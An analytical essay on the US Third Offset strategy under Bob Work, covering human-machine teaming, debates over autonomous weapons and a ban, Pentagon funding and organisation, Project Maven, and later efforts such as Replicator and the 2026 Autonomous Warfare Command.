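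For the larger claim, that a person and a machine together beat a machine alone, he turned to chess. A computer defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. But in 2005 two amateurs with three personal computers won a tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who had computers too. Work credited the combination of human strategy with "the tactical acuity of a computer". (He also seemed to credit Kasparov, who did not play in the event but made it famous by writing about it.)

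Chess no longer supports the claim. The best programs now rate hundreds of points above any human champion. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may consult these programs for days, nearly all games end in draws, so a human partner can add very little. The 2005 result comes from a short period when computers were strong but still had weaknesses that a careful person could spot. Work himself told his Brussels audience about AlphaGo, a Google program that had just beaten a leading Go player in four games out of five without a human partner.

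People may stay useful for longer in war than in chess, because much of war is hidden and the opponent can change the rules. That depends on whether they can tell when the machine is wrong. Suppose a machine makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and gets 90 right, and a commander overrules ten of them. If the commander picks the ten at random, on average nine right answers become wrong and one wrong answer becomes right, leaving 82 right. The commander improves on the machine only if more than half of the overruled decisions were wrong.

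Work saw part of this problem. He told the Brookings audience that he wanted commanders to treat the machine's advice as a set of options, and that if they were simply going to obey it, the military might as well "go automatic". He also worried that an opponent could tamper with a learning machine and teach it the wrong things, and he had asked the Defense Science Board to study this. But commanders who judge the advice for themselves still need a way to recognise the machine's errors, and Work did not say how much testing would give them one.

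### Assisted soldiers and unmanned partners

Assisted human operations, the third building block, covered equipment that warns a person or takes over part of the work, as a car does when it beeps at a driver drifting out of lane. Work distinguished this from "enhanced" operations, which change the body, for example by genetically modifying soldiers to go 48 hours without sleep. He said in December 2015 that adversaries were pursuing enhancement and that this frightened the Pentagon, but he gave no evidence that they were.

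According to Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy*, Work told the Atlantic Council in May 2016 that he thought of Iron Man, the comic-book hero in a powered suit, rather than the Terminator. US Special Operations Command was trying to build such a suit but gave up in 2019. Work had also guaranteed that infantry would soon have wearable electronics and head-up displays. In 2021, the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to about $22 billion for a headset, but soldiers who tested it complained of headaches and nausea, and the defence company Anduril took over the programme in 2025.

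Cockpit automation did better. DARPA's ALIAS project, which Work misremembered as "Alice", aimed to let aircraft fly with smaller crews. In February 2022 it flew a Black Hawk helicopter with nobody on board. The technology succeeded, but it no longer fits neatly in a category about assisting people, because it can fly the aircraft without a crew.

The fourth building block was human-machine combat teaming, in which people and unmanned systems operate together. Typically the drone searches ahead and the crew decides how to respond to what it finds. Work named two existing pairs, the Army's Apache attack helicopter with the Gray Eagle drone and the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft with the larger Triton drone. The Navy declared Triton ready for operations in 2023 but cut its planned purchase from about 70 aircraft to 27. In 2025 the Pentagon told the Army to stop buying Gray Eagles, which it considered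 obsolete. Teaming has continued despite both decisions, but large, slow drones are poorly suited to the dense air defences that Work was worried about.

Work also described large unmanned submarines that would release medium-sized ones, which would release smaller ones and form a network. One commander would direct a whole swarm, although at the time a single drone needed several operators. He told Brimley that if the first thing through a breach in ten years was not an unmanned system, "shame on us". By December 2025, when the ten years ended, Ukrainian troops had mounted assaults using only ground robots and drones, while US ground forces were still mostly experimenting.

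### Seven missiles and one network

The last building block was network-enabled weapons hardened against jamming and cyber attack. A person chooses the target, and the weapon navigates to it and can take new instructions on the way. Work compared the hardening to the Cold War practice of protecting every major system against electromagnetic pulse, the burst of energy from a nuclear explosion that can destroy electronics. He told Brookings that existing equipment dated from before the cyber threat, and that he would fix it before building a larger force.

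Work's example was the Small Diameter Bomb, which the Pentagon was modifying to work without satellite navigation. A ground-launched version that the United States sent to Ukraine performed poorly in 2024, and officials blamed Russian jamming among other causes. That version may have lacked the changes Work described, but its poor performance supports his view of the threat from jamming.

All five building blocks were to "ride on the back of a learning network", and Work explained how with an imaginary attack on a group of warships. US forces launch seven missiles, one of which flies high and monitors how the ships defend themselves. It detects something not in its library of known defences and reports it over the network. A learning machine works out a response and sends it to the mission commander, who adjusts the plan and orders a change in the missiles' software. The next seven missiles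 are more likely to get through.

The attack uses networked weapons, a learning system, a decision aid for the commander, and teamwork between the commander and the missiles. It makes little use of assisted operations, although by September 2016 Work was defining them as plugging every pilot, soldier, sailor and marine into the same network.

The benefit of reprogramming missiles between salvos depends heavily on the connections, as a rough calculation illustrates. Suppose each missile has a 20% chance of getting through, so a salvo of seven averages 1.4 hits, and the right software change would double that to 2.8 for the second salvo. Five steps must succeed first: seeing the new defence, reporting it, finding an answer, approving it and reprogramming the missiles. If each step works 90% of the time, all five work 59% of the time, and the second salvo averages about 2.2 hits. If jamming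 cuts the two steps that depend on radio links to 50% each, all five work only 18% of the time, and the average falls to about 1.7 hits, which removes most of the benefit. An opponent who could insert a false update would do more harm, because all seven missiles would fail in the same way.

Work acknowledged "a lot of skepticism" inside the department that anyone could perfect and protect such a network. He answered that good design from the start, combined with defences that learn, would make it possible, and that it was in any case "a requirement". But requiring a secure network does not show that anyone knows how to build one, and none of the five building blocks was a fallback if the network failed.

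### Who decides to use lethal force

Work said in December 2015 that only humans should decide when to use lethal force, but he wanted machines to defend against attacks too fast for people to handle. His usual example was 60 missiles arriving at once. He noted that the Navy's Aegis air-defence system had included an automatic option for this since 1986. A person switches it on, and the system then chooses its targets within a narrow defensive task. In the same speech, he made this exception for cyber defence too. A year later, he told the Brookings audience that he could conceive of delegating authority to a machine only where faster-than-human reactions were critical, and he counted electronic warfare among those cases.

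Work introduced the weapons in the last building block as "semi-autonomous" but called them "autonomous" when he summed up moments later. Under US policy, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks targets that a person has selected, while an autonomous one can select and attack targets by itself once someone has activated it. The *Defense Primer* (2021), from the Congressional Research Service, likewise distinguishes lethal autonomous weapons from guided missiles that people send against targets they have identified. The Pentagon's directive on the subject, which CNAS (2023) published with annotations, covers both kinds and prohibits neither.

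The slip matters because Work's later examples fall on both sides of the distinction. In Brussels he said that humans would always make decisions on lethal force, "period. End of story", and that no US weapon would survey a group of people and pick one to shoot. Eight months later he told the Brookings audience about a Second World War air group commander in the Pacific who ordered his pilots to attack a carrier if they could find one, otherwise a battleship, then a heavy cruiser, and so on. "That's exactly what we'll tell autonomous machines", Work said. A person would set the priorities, but the machine would find the ships and decide which one to hit. That fits the definition of an autonomous weapon, and it is an attack rather than a defence. Work's rule therefore seems to have meant that people decide what kinds of target to attack, a much weaker promise than his Brussels remarks suggested.

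### The argument over a ban

After leaving the Pentagon, Work became vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created to advise on keeping a US lead in the technology. In August 2019 he attacked the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of 113 organisations that wanted a treaty. According to Breaking Defense's *Campaign To Stop Killer Robots ‘Unethical’ & ‘Immoral’* (2019), he said that the weapon the campaign feared, one that chose its own targets without supervision, did not exist, and that he saw no evidence a Western army would use it. He also argued that a ban would stop AI from helping analysts, gunners and pilots identify targets, and that soldiers and civilians would die as a result.

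These two complaints are hard to reconcile, because a definition that covers only a weapon nobody has would not restrict ordinary targeting aids. Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, replied that it sought meaningful human control over the use of force, and that a preventive ban has to come before the weapon exists. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, agreed with Work that robot tanks and fighters were not the greatest danger. He feared cheap swarming drones, which terrorists or brutal governments could use for mass killing. He suggested that Work propose treaty language that would prevent such weapons while protecting the uses Work valued.

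Work was more afraid of AI in command posts. He imagined a system that would launch nuclear weapons when certain conditions were met, or one in a Chinese headquarters that recommended a pre-emptive strike because the Americans seemed about to attack. This fear follows from his account of guided-munitions warfare, in which whoever shoots first has the advantage.

In its interim report of November 2019, the commission urged the United States to examine "concepts for AI-enabled autonomous operations", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD Should Consider Truly Autonomous Weapons* (2019). Work went further in January 2021. Dastin and Dave's *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons* reported him as saying that autonomous weapons should make fewer mistakes than people do, and that it was "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis". In its final report that March,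 the commission rejected a global ban, partly because Russian or Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones", as quoted in The Next Web's *National security commission led by ex-Google CEO urges US to ignore calls* (2021). A chapter of that report, NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, argued that such weapons could reduce civilian casualties if people designed, tested and used them properly.

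Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons* disputed the moral imperative. It drew on recommendations from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which wanted strict limits on the types of weapon and where armies use them, and wanted people to be able to supervise the weapons, intervene and switch them off. It also objected that software has no moral or legal agency, which better accuracy would not change. Better accuracy may not reduce deaths either, because a weapon that makes half as many mistakes per attack will still kill more bystanders if its low cost leads armies to make three times as many attacks.

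Work's proposals were more restrained than his attacks on the campaign. In April 2021 he published CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, which set out seven principles intended to preserve human judgment and responsibility in the use of force. He later told reporters that Western militaries saw AI mainly as a way to help people make better decisions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Could Intensify Wars; US Backs Limits* noted that he was by then listed as chairman of the board of an AI contractor, which gave him a financial interest in the outcome.

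On 21 November 2026, countries at UN talks in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the agreement left open whether any rules would be binding, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The talks work by consensus, so any one country can block a text. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have already appeared in some conflicts. If they are right, Work's main objection in 2019, that the weapon did not exist, no longer holds.

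### Would authoritarian states automate more?

Work gave another argument for keeping people at the centre, which he called a hypothesis. He argued that authoritarian governments distrust their own people and will therefore "naturally gravitate" toward full automation, while the United States will gain from the initiative of people who grew up in a democracy. He cited the Soviet reconnaissance-strike complex, which its designers had conceived as fully automatic, and a prediction by Russia's top general, Valery Gerasimov, of robotic units that could fight independently. US battle networks, he said, had developed around chat rooms in which pilots told each other what had worked. He thought the United States would also benefit in the long run if competition forced authoritarian armies to trust their junior officers more.

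But a government that fears losing control has reason to distrust machines as well. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to order a nuclear counterattack if its leaders were dead. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic version and rejected it, leaving the last step to officers in a bunker. By 2019 China had told the UN talks that it supported a ban on using autonomous weapons, though it reserved the right to develop them. In 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Such statements are easy to make, but they do not point toward full automation.

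Democracies have automated whenever they needed to. The United States built Aegis, Israel built Iron Dome, and Ukraine has fitted attack drones with software that completes the strike after Russian jamming cuts the link to the pilot. No public data compare how much different armies delegate to machines, so Work's hypothesis remains open. Jamming and attacks at machine speed, pressures Work himself identified, explain these cases better than the type of government does, and they affect the United States as much as its rivals.

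## How the strategy was organised and funded, and what came of it

Work had to turn his argument into programmes before the Obama administration ended in January 2017. In June 2014, five months before the launch memo, he and his aides Greg Grant and Ylli Bajraktari divided the job into five lines of effort, according to Gentile and colleagues:

- strategy, which meant persuading the government to treat China and Russia as competitors and possible adversaries instead of likely partners;
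- operational concepts, which every service would have to revise to make use of new technology;
- innovation, which included the 2014 LRRDPP and a check on whether each idea was feasible;
- wargaming, to estimate what a technology or concept would be worth in a war;
- information management, which meant deciding what to reveal and what to conceal.

Work used small sums to change habits, for example in wargaming. In a memo of February 2015 he complained that the department's ability to test ideas through wargames had "atrophied". He and General Paul Selva, who became vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs that summer, also found that the organisations running wargames rarely shared the results. They moved some of the services' wargaming money into a central fund. Anyone could apply for a grant, but applicants had to post their preliminary findings in a shared archive. Selva said in 2017 that there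 was no shortage of applications, though that doesn't show whether the games led to better operational concepts.

Deciding which weapons to reveal and which to conceal was more awkward, because an opponent who knows enough about a weapon to be deterred by it can also start work on a counter. In December 2015 Work said he wanted competitors "to wonder what's behind the black curtain". Hinting at secret weapons may worry a cautious opponent, but a confident one may decide that they don't exist.

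### The panel and the Breakfast Club

Every quarter, the Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel brought together 15 to 20 senior people from all four services, the regional commands and the civilian side of the Pentagon. Work led it with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, at first Admiral James Winnefeld, and Stephanie O'Sullivan represented the intelligence agencies. Its job was to get them to look at the same problems and to connect projects that might otherwise have stayed separate.

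A working group of colonels, lieutenant colonels and civilians of similar rank drafted papers, set the panel's agenda and checked Work's speeches. They met twice a month at 8:30 in the morning and called themselves the Breakfast Club. Bajraktari estimated that about a third of them believed in the Third Offset at the start, a third came because they were ordered to, and a third were curious sceptics.

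Many of their superiors, who had already sat through the "revolution in military affairs" of the 1990s and "transformation" under Donald Rumsfeld, hoped to outlast this effort too. In March 2015 Winnefeld told the panel he had heard that many of them planned to stall, and that this would be a mistake. Christine Wormuth, then the Pentagon's policy chief, compared the early meetings to being told to eat her vegetables, but she came to think they were important. Selva thought the Islamic State had helped change minds, because officers could see what it was doing with cheap drones.

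### DARPA, the Strategic Capabilities Office and the Defense Innovation Unit

Work divided the search for technology by how soon it might be ready to use. DARPA looked 20 or more years ahead. The Strategic Capabilities Office, which Ash Carter had created in 2012 as deputy defense secretary, looked for new uses for weapons the military already owned. The Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), which Carter proposed in April 2015 as defense secretary, was meant to bring in commercial technology, especially from Silicon Valley.

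The Strategic Capabilities Office could move quickly because it started from existing designs. Its best-known success was adapting the SM-6, a missile built to shoot down aircraft, to hit ships as well. It also worked on firing a shell designed for the electromagnetic railgun from ordinary guns, as a cheap defence against missiles. This directly addressed the cost problem that made parity in guided munitions so dangerous for the defender.

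DIUx took its inspiration from In-Q-Tel, the venture capital firm the CIA set up in 1999. In-Q-Tel takes a share in the companies it backs, which deters some companies, so DIUx offered contracts instead. Raj Shah, who took over the unit in 2016 after its slow start, said it averaged 60 days from announcing a need to signing a contract, and expected delivery within six months. He also asked the military customer to contribute its own money to prove that the need was real.

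One of these customers was the Navy SEALs, who wanted to protect the first person through a door. DIUx found five engineers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who built a small drone to fly in first, map the room and locate the people inside. The contract cost $1.5 million. Shah told the RAND historians that the main value of such projects was to show the Pentagon that it could buy things differently. That aim was sensible for a purchasing office, but far more modest than offsetting China's missile force.

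### What the money covered

Work had no large new fund to spend. In a February 2016 interview, published as Breaking Defense's *DepSecDef Work Details 2017 Budget* (2016), he said, "We don't have enough money to do everything we want to do". He wanted another year to think before making "any firm bets", and in the meantime planned to fund as many demonstrations as he could so that the next administration could choose among them.

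Two months earlier, Work had told CNAS to expect about $12 billion to $15 billion in the 2017 budget for wargaming, experiments and demonstrations to test his five building blocks. The Pentagon then requested $3.6 billion for the Third Offset in fiscal year 2017 and $18 billion over five years, with more than $6 billion going to classified capabilities, Inside Defense reported. Work was probably referring to the five-year plan that goes with each budget, in which case the request exceeded his figure by about $3 billion to $6 billion. If he meant 2017 alone, it was only about a quarter to a third of what he had said to expect.

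The Third Offset was a small share of the Department of Defense's budget request for 2017, about 0.6% of $582.7 billion. The five-year sum was exactly five times the first year's, which left no room for overall growth as demonstrations turned into weapons. Work confirmed this at Brookings in December 2016, saying "we don't have the tails in our budget to sustain them". He presented this as a deliberate choice that would leave his successors free to set their own priorities.

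The totals depend heavily on what officials counted. In early 2015 the Pentagon described its entire science and technology budget, about $12 billion a year, as funding for the effort, though much of that research would have gone ahead without Work.

Two accounts of the Strategic Capabilities Office's funding also give different figures, but both show fast growth from a very low base. Gentile and colleagues put its budget at $125 million in 2014 and $530 million in 2016. Work told Breaking Defense that its projects had grown from under $200 million a year to over $1 billion. He was describing a portfolio spread across the services, so his figure may include money from their budgets as well as the office's own.

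### Ships, squadrons and small successes

The services objected mainly that new technology would leave them with fewer brigades, squadrons and ships. Work and Selva thought the services cared too much about the size of the force. Jim McCarthy, a retired Navy officer who had worked on the service's budget plans, told the RAND historians that the Navy accepted the case for modernisation but still had to carry out its existing missions with its existing fleet. He said it could redesign that fleet only if it stopped doing something. He pointed out that Britain's Royal Navy had largely done without its own aircraft for some years so that it could afford new carriers and F-35s.

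Work succeeded only partly in putting modernisation ahead of force size in the 2017 budget. The Navy needed 308 ships but had planned to build up to 321, and Work said it was sacrificing aircraft, munitions, unmanned submarines and electronic warfare equipment to do so. He and Carter cut the planned number of small, lightly armed Littoral Combat Ships from 52 to 40. Work had also supported a temporary cut in the Air Force from 54 fighter squadrons to 49, by retiring old A-10 attack aircraft, to buy F-35s faster. Congress refused twice, and the wars against the Islamic State and in Ukraine raised demand, so the Air Force kept its squadrons and gave up some modernisation. The Army also gave up modernisation to pay for readiness.

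Of the three military departments, only the Navy gave up numbers for capability. The services had practical reasons to object, as well as institutional self-interest. A better ship can't be in two places at once, and Breaking Defense judged that the new fleet would suit a major war better than peacetime patrols. Numbers also matter in a major war because a small force can run out of missiles or lose too many ships in the first exchange, as Work's own account of missile salvos implies.

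Work and Carter therefore settled for small successes. Gentile and colleagues credit this choice mainly to Carter but say that it matched Work's thinking. Shah said the Pentagon would have rejected a multibillion-dollar proposal from DIUx without considering it, whereas modest projects let him "put some wins on the board". The approach avoided a fight that Work would probably have lost. Its weakness, which Assault Breaker had exposed in the 1980s, was that a demonstration can succeed years before anyone pays for the weapon.

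### Project Maven

The panel supervised three "pathfinder" projects to show what the Third Offset could do. One used AI to help analysts search satellite images for signs of North Korean missiles. Another was a centre where the military and intelligence agencies could jointly manage satellites under attack. This centre became the National Space Defense Center in 2017. The third, Project Maven, became by far the most famous.

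Work created Maven, formally the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, with a memo of 26 April 2017, less than three months before he left office. Its purpose was to turn the Pentagon's enormous volume of data into useful intelligence "at speed". It started with video from drones over Iraq and Syria, because they recorded far more than analysts could watch. People labelled objects such as vehicles and buildings in existing footage, and engineers used the labels to train software to find similar objects in new footage. An analyst then judged what the software had marked. Maven thus applied Work's first building block, a learning system that supports a human analyst, on a scale small enough to try within months.

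Google supplied some of the image-recognition software. When its employees found out, thousands signed a letter in the spring of 2018 saying the company should not be in "the business of war", and some resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Gentile and colleagues call this an ironic blow, because Work had built his strategy on the belief that commercial firms now led in the technologies he needed. He had thought a good deal about how to make the Pentagon a better customer, but a supplier's employees could still refuse to work for it.

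The protest led Google to stop working on Maven, but other companies took over, above all the data-analysis firm Palantir. Maven grew from a video tool into a system that combines data from many sensors and helps military staffs select targets. Google dropped its ban on weapons work in February 2025. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Palantir's Maven Smart System a programme of record, with stable long-term funding, by the end of September.

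Maven is the clearest example of a project that Work's panel started and the US military still uses. It is weaker evidence that his strategy would succeed against China or Russia. The Islamic State could not shoot down large drones or jam their links across a whole region, so Maven's first users received steady video that a stronger opponent would try to cut off.

### The end of the panel and the 2018 National Defense Strategy

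The Third Offset continued after the change of president in 2017 but wound down after Work left that July. James Mattis, Trump's first defense secretary, told Selva that it was a method for finding new capabilities, not a strategy. Patrick Shanahan, a former Boeing executive who replaced Work, preferred to make existing operations routine. He chaired the panel only once, for a briefing on Maven. Kathryn Harris, who had been Hagel's special assistant, believed conversations after that briefing led to the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The panel last met in June or July 2018, and the Breakfast Club ended too. That August Shanahan made DIUx permanent and dropped "Experimental" from its name, which became the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU).

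By January 2018, the Pentagon had adopted much of Work's diagnosis. In that month's National Defense Strategy, Mattis wrote that competition between states, "not terrorism", was now the main concern of US national security. He warned that the military's advantage was eroding, named AI and autonomy among the technologies that mattered most, and accepted that private companies were driving much of the innovation. Two years earlier, the White House had been telling Pentagon leaders to avoid the phrase "great power competition".

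Work regarded the 2018 National Defense Strategy as essentially the Third Offset. Elbridge Colby, then a senior official in the Pentagon's strategy office, agreed that it could not have existed without Work's effort, but thought it was broader and less focused on technology. Colby was well placed to judge, though he was also a friend of Work's from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Trump had campaigned on confronting China, and Chinese and Russian behaviour was persuading even people who had never heard of Work's panel that a change was needed. Gentile and colleagues accept that nobody can prove a direct link between the Third Offset and the 2018 strategy, but conclude that Work probably gave focus to a change that was already under way.

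RAND's 2021 history of the Third Offset concluded that the effort had not produced a set of capabilities that offset those of China and Russia during its short life, and that it was too early to say whether it ever would. But it also found that the effort had markedly changed how the Pentagon thought about great powers, commercial technology and its own way of doing business. This second finding relies heavily on the memories of people who had worked on the project, one of whom, Wormuth, directed the RAND programme that produced the history. The 2018 National Defense Strategy is firmer evidence of the change, since anyone can compare it with what Work had been saying since 2014.

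In October 2025, the think tank where Work had developed his ideas described US modernisation as stuck in a "developmental cul-de-sac" while China steadily shifted the balance in its favour (CNAS, 2025). It blamed budgets that favoured long-term development over weapons available soon. Work's demonstrations were too small to have caused this, and he had wanted shorter development times. But he had left the step from demonstration to production to his successors, and CNAS found the Pentagon stuck at that step.

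### Replicator and the Autonomous Warfare Command

Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks tried to take that step in August 2023 with Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline the Pentagon had received hundreds. Replicator's one documented link to the Third Offset is DIU, which Hicks gave a leading part in running the programme. Its reasoning differed somewhat, because an offset strategy is supposed to avoid a contest of numbers, and Hicks wanted to counter China's numbers with large numbers of American machines that would be harder to plan for and to hit.

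The Pentagon later moved Replicator's work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. A spending plan reported by Defense One (2026) in February gave the group $500 million and raised the budget of DIU, which had awarded only small contracts under Shah, from $1.3 billion to $2 billion. At the briefing on the 2027 budget request, transcribed by Rev, officials promised the largest investment ever in drone warfare. If Congress agrees, the Pentagon will have the money that Work's demonstrations lacked about ten years earlier.

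Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech at Quantico, Virginia, on 30 September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone*). It would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), with the same standing as the commands that run US operations in Europe or the Pacific. Its purpose would be to advance autonomous and robotic capabilities across the services, and the Pentagon planned to establish it late in 2027 (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). Two months after the speech, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the preparations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

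The command looks like something Work would have wanted, but that doesn't mean it grew out of his programme. Tucker (2026), in *The Pentagon’s autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new*, linked it to Maven and wrote that it was "not starting from scratch". That shows the command can learn from Maven, but not that Work's programme led to it. The war in Ukraine, where both sides use drones in enormous numbers, would be reason enough to create it even if the Third Offset had never existed.

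Work told Brookings that AI and autonomy should spread through every part of the battle network, from sensors to weapons. A separate Autonomous Warfare Command could instead make them one organisation's speciality. Hegseth may have reduced that risk by having each service set up a component of the command, as Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. The services will then have to choose, as they did under Work, between paying for unmanned systems and keeping their existing ships, squadrons and brigades.
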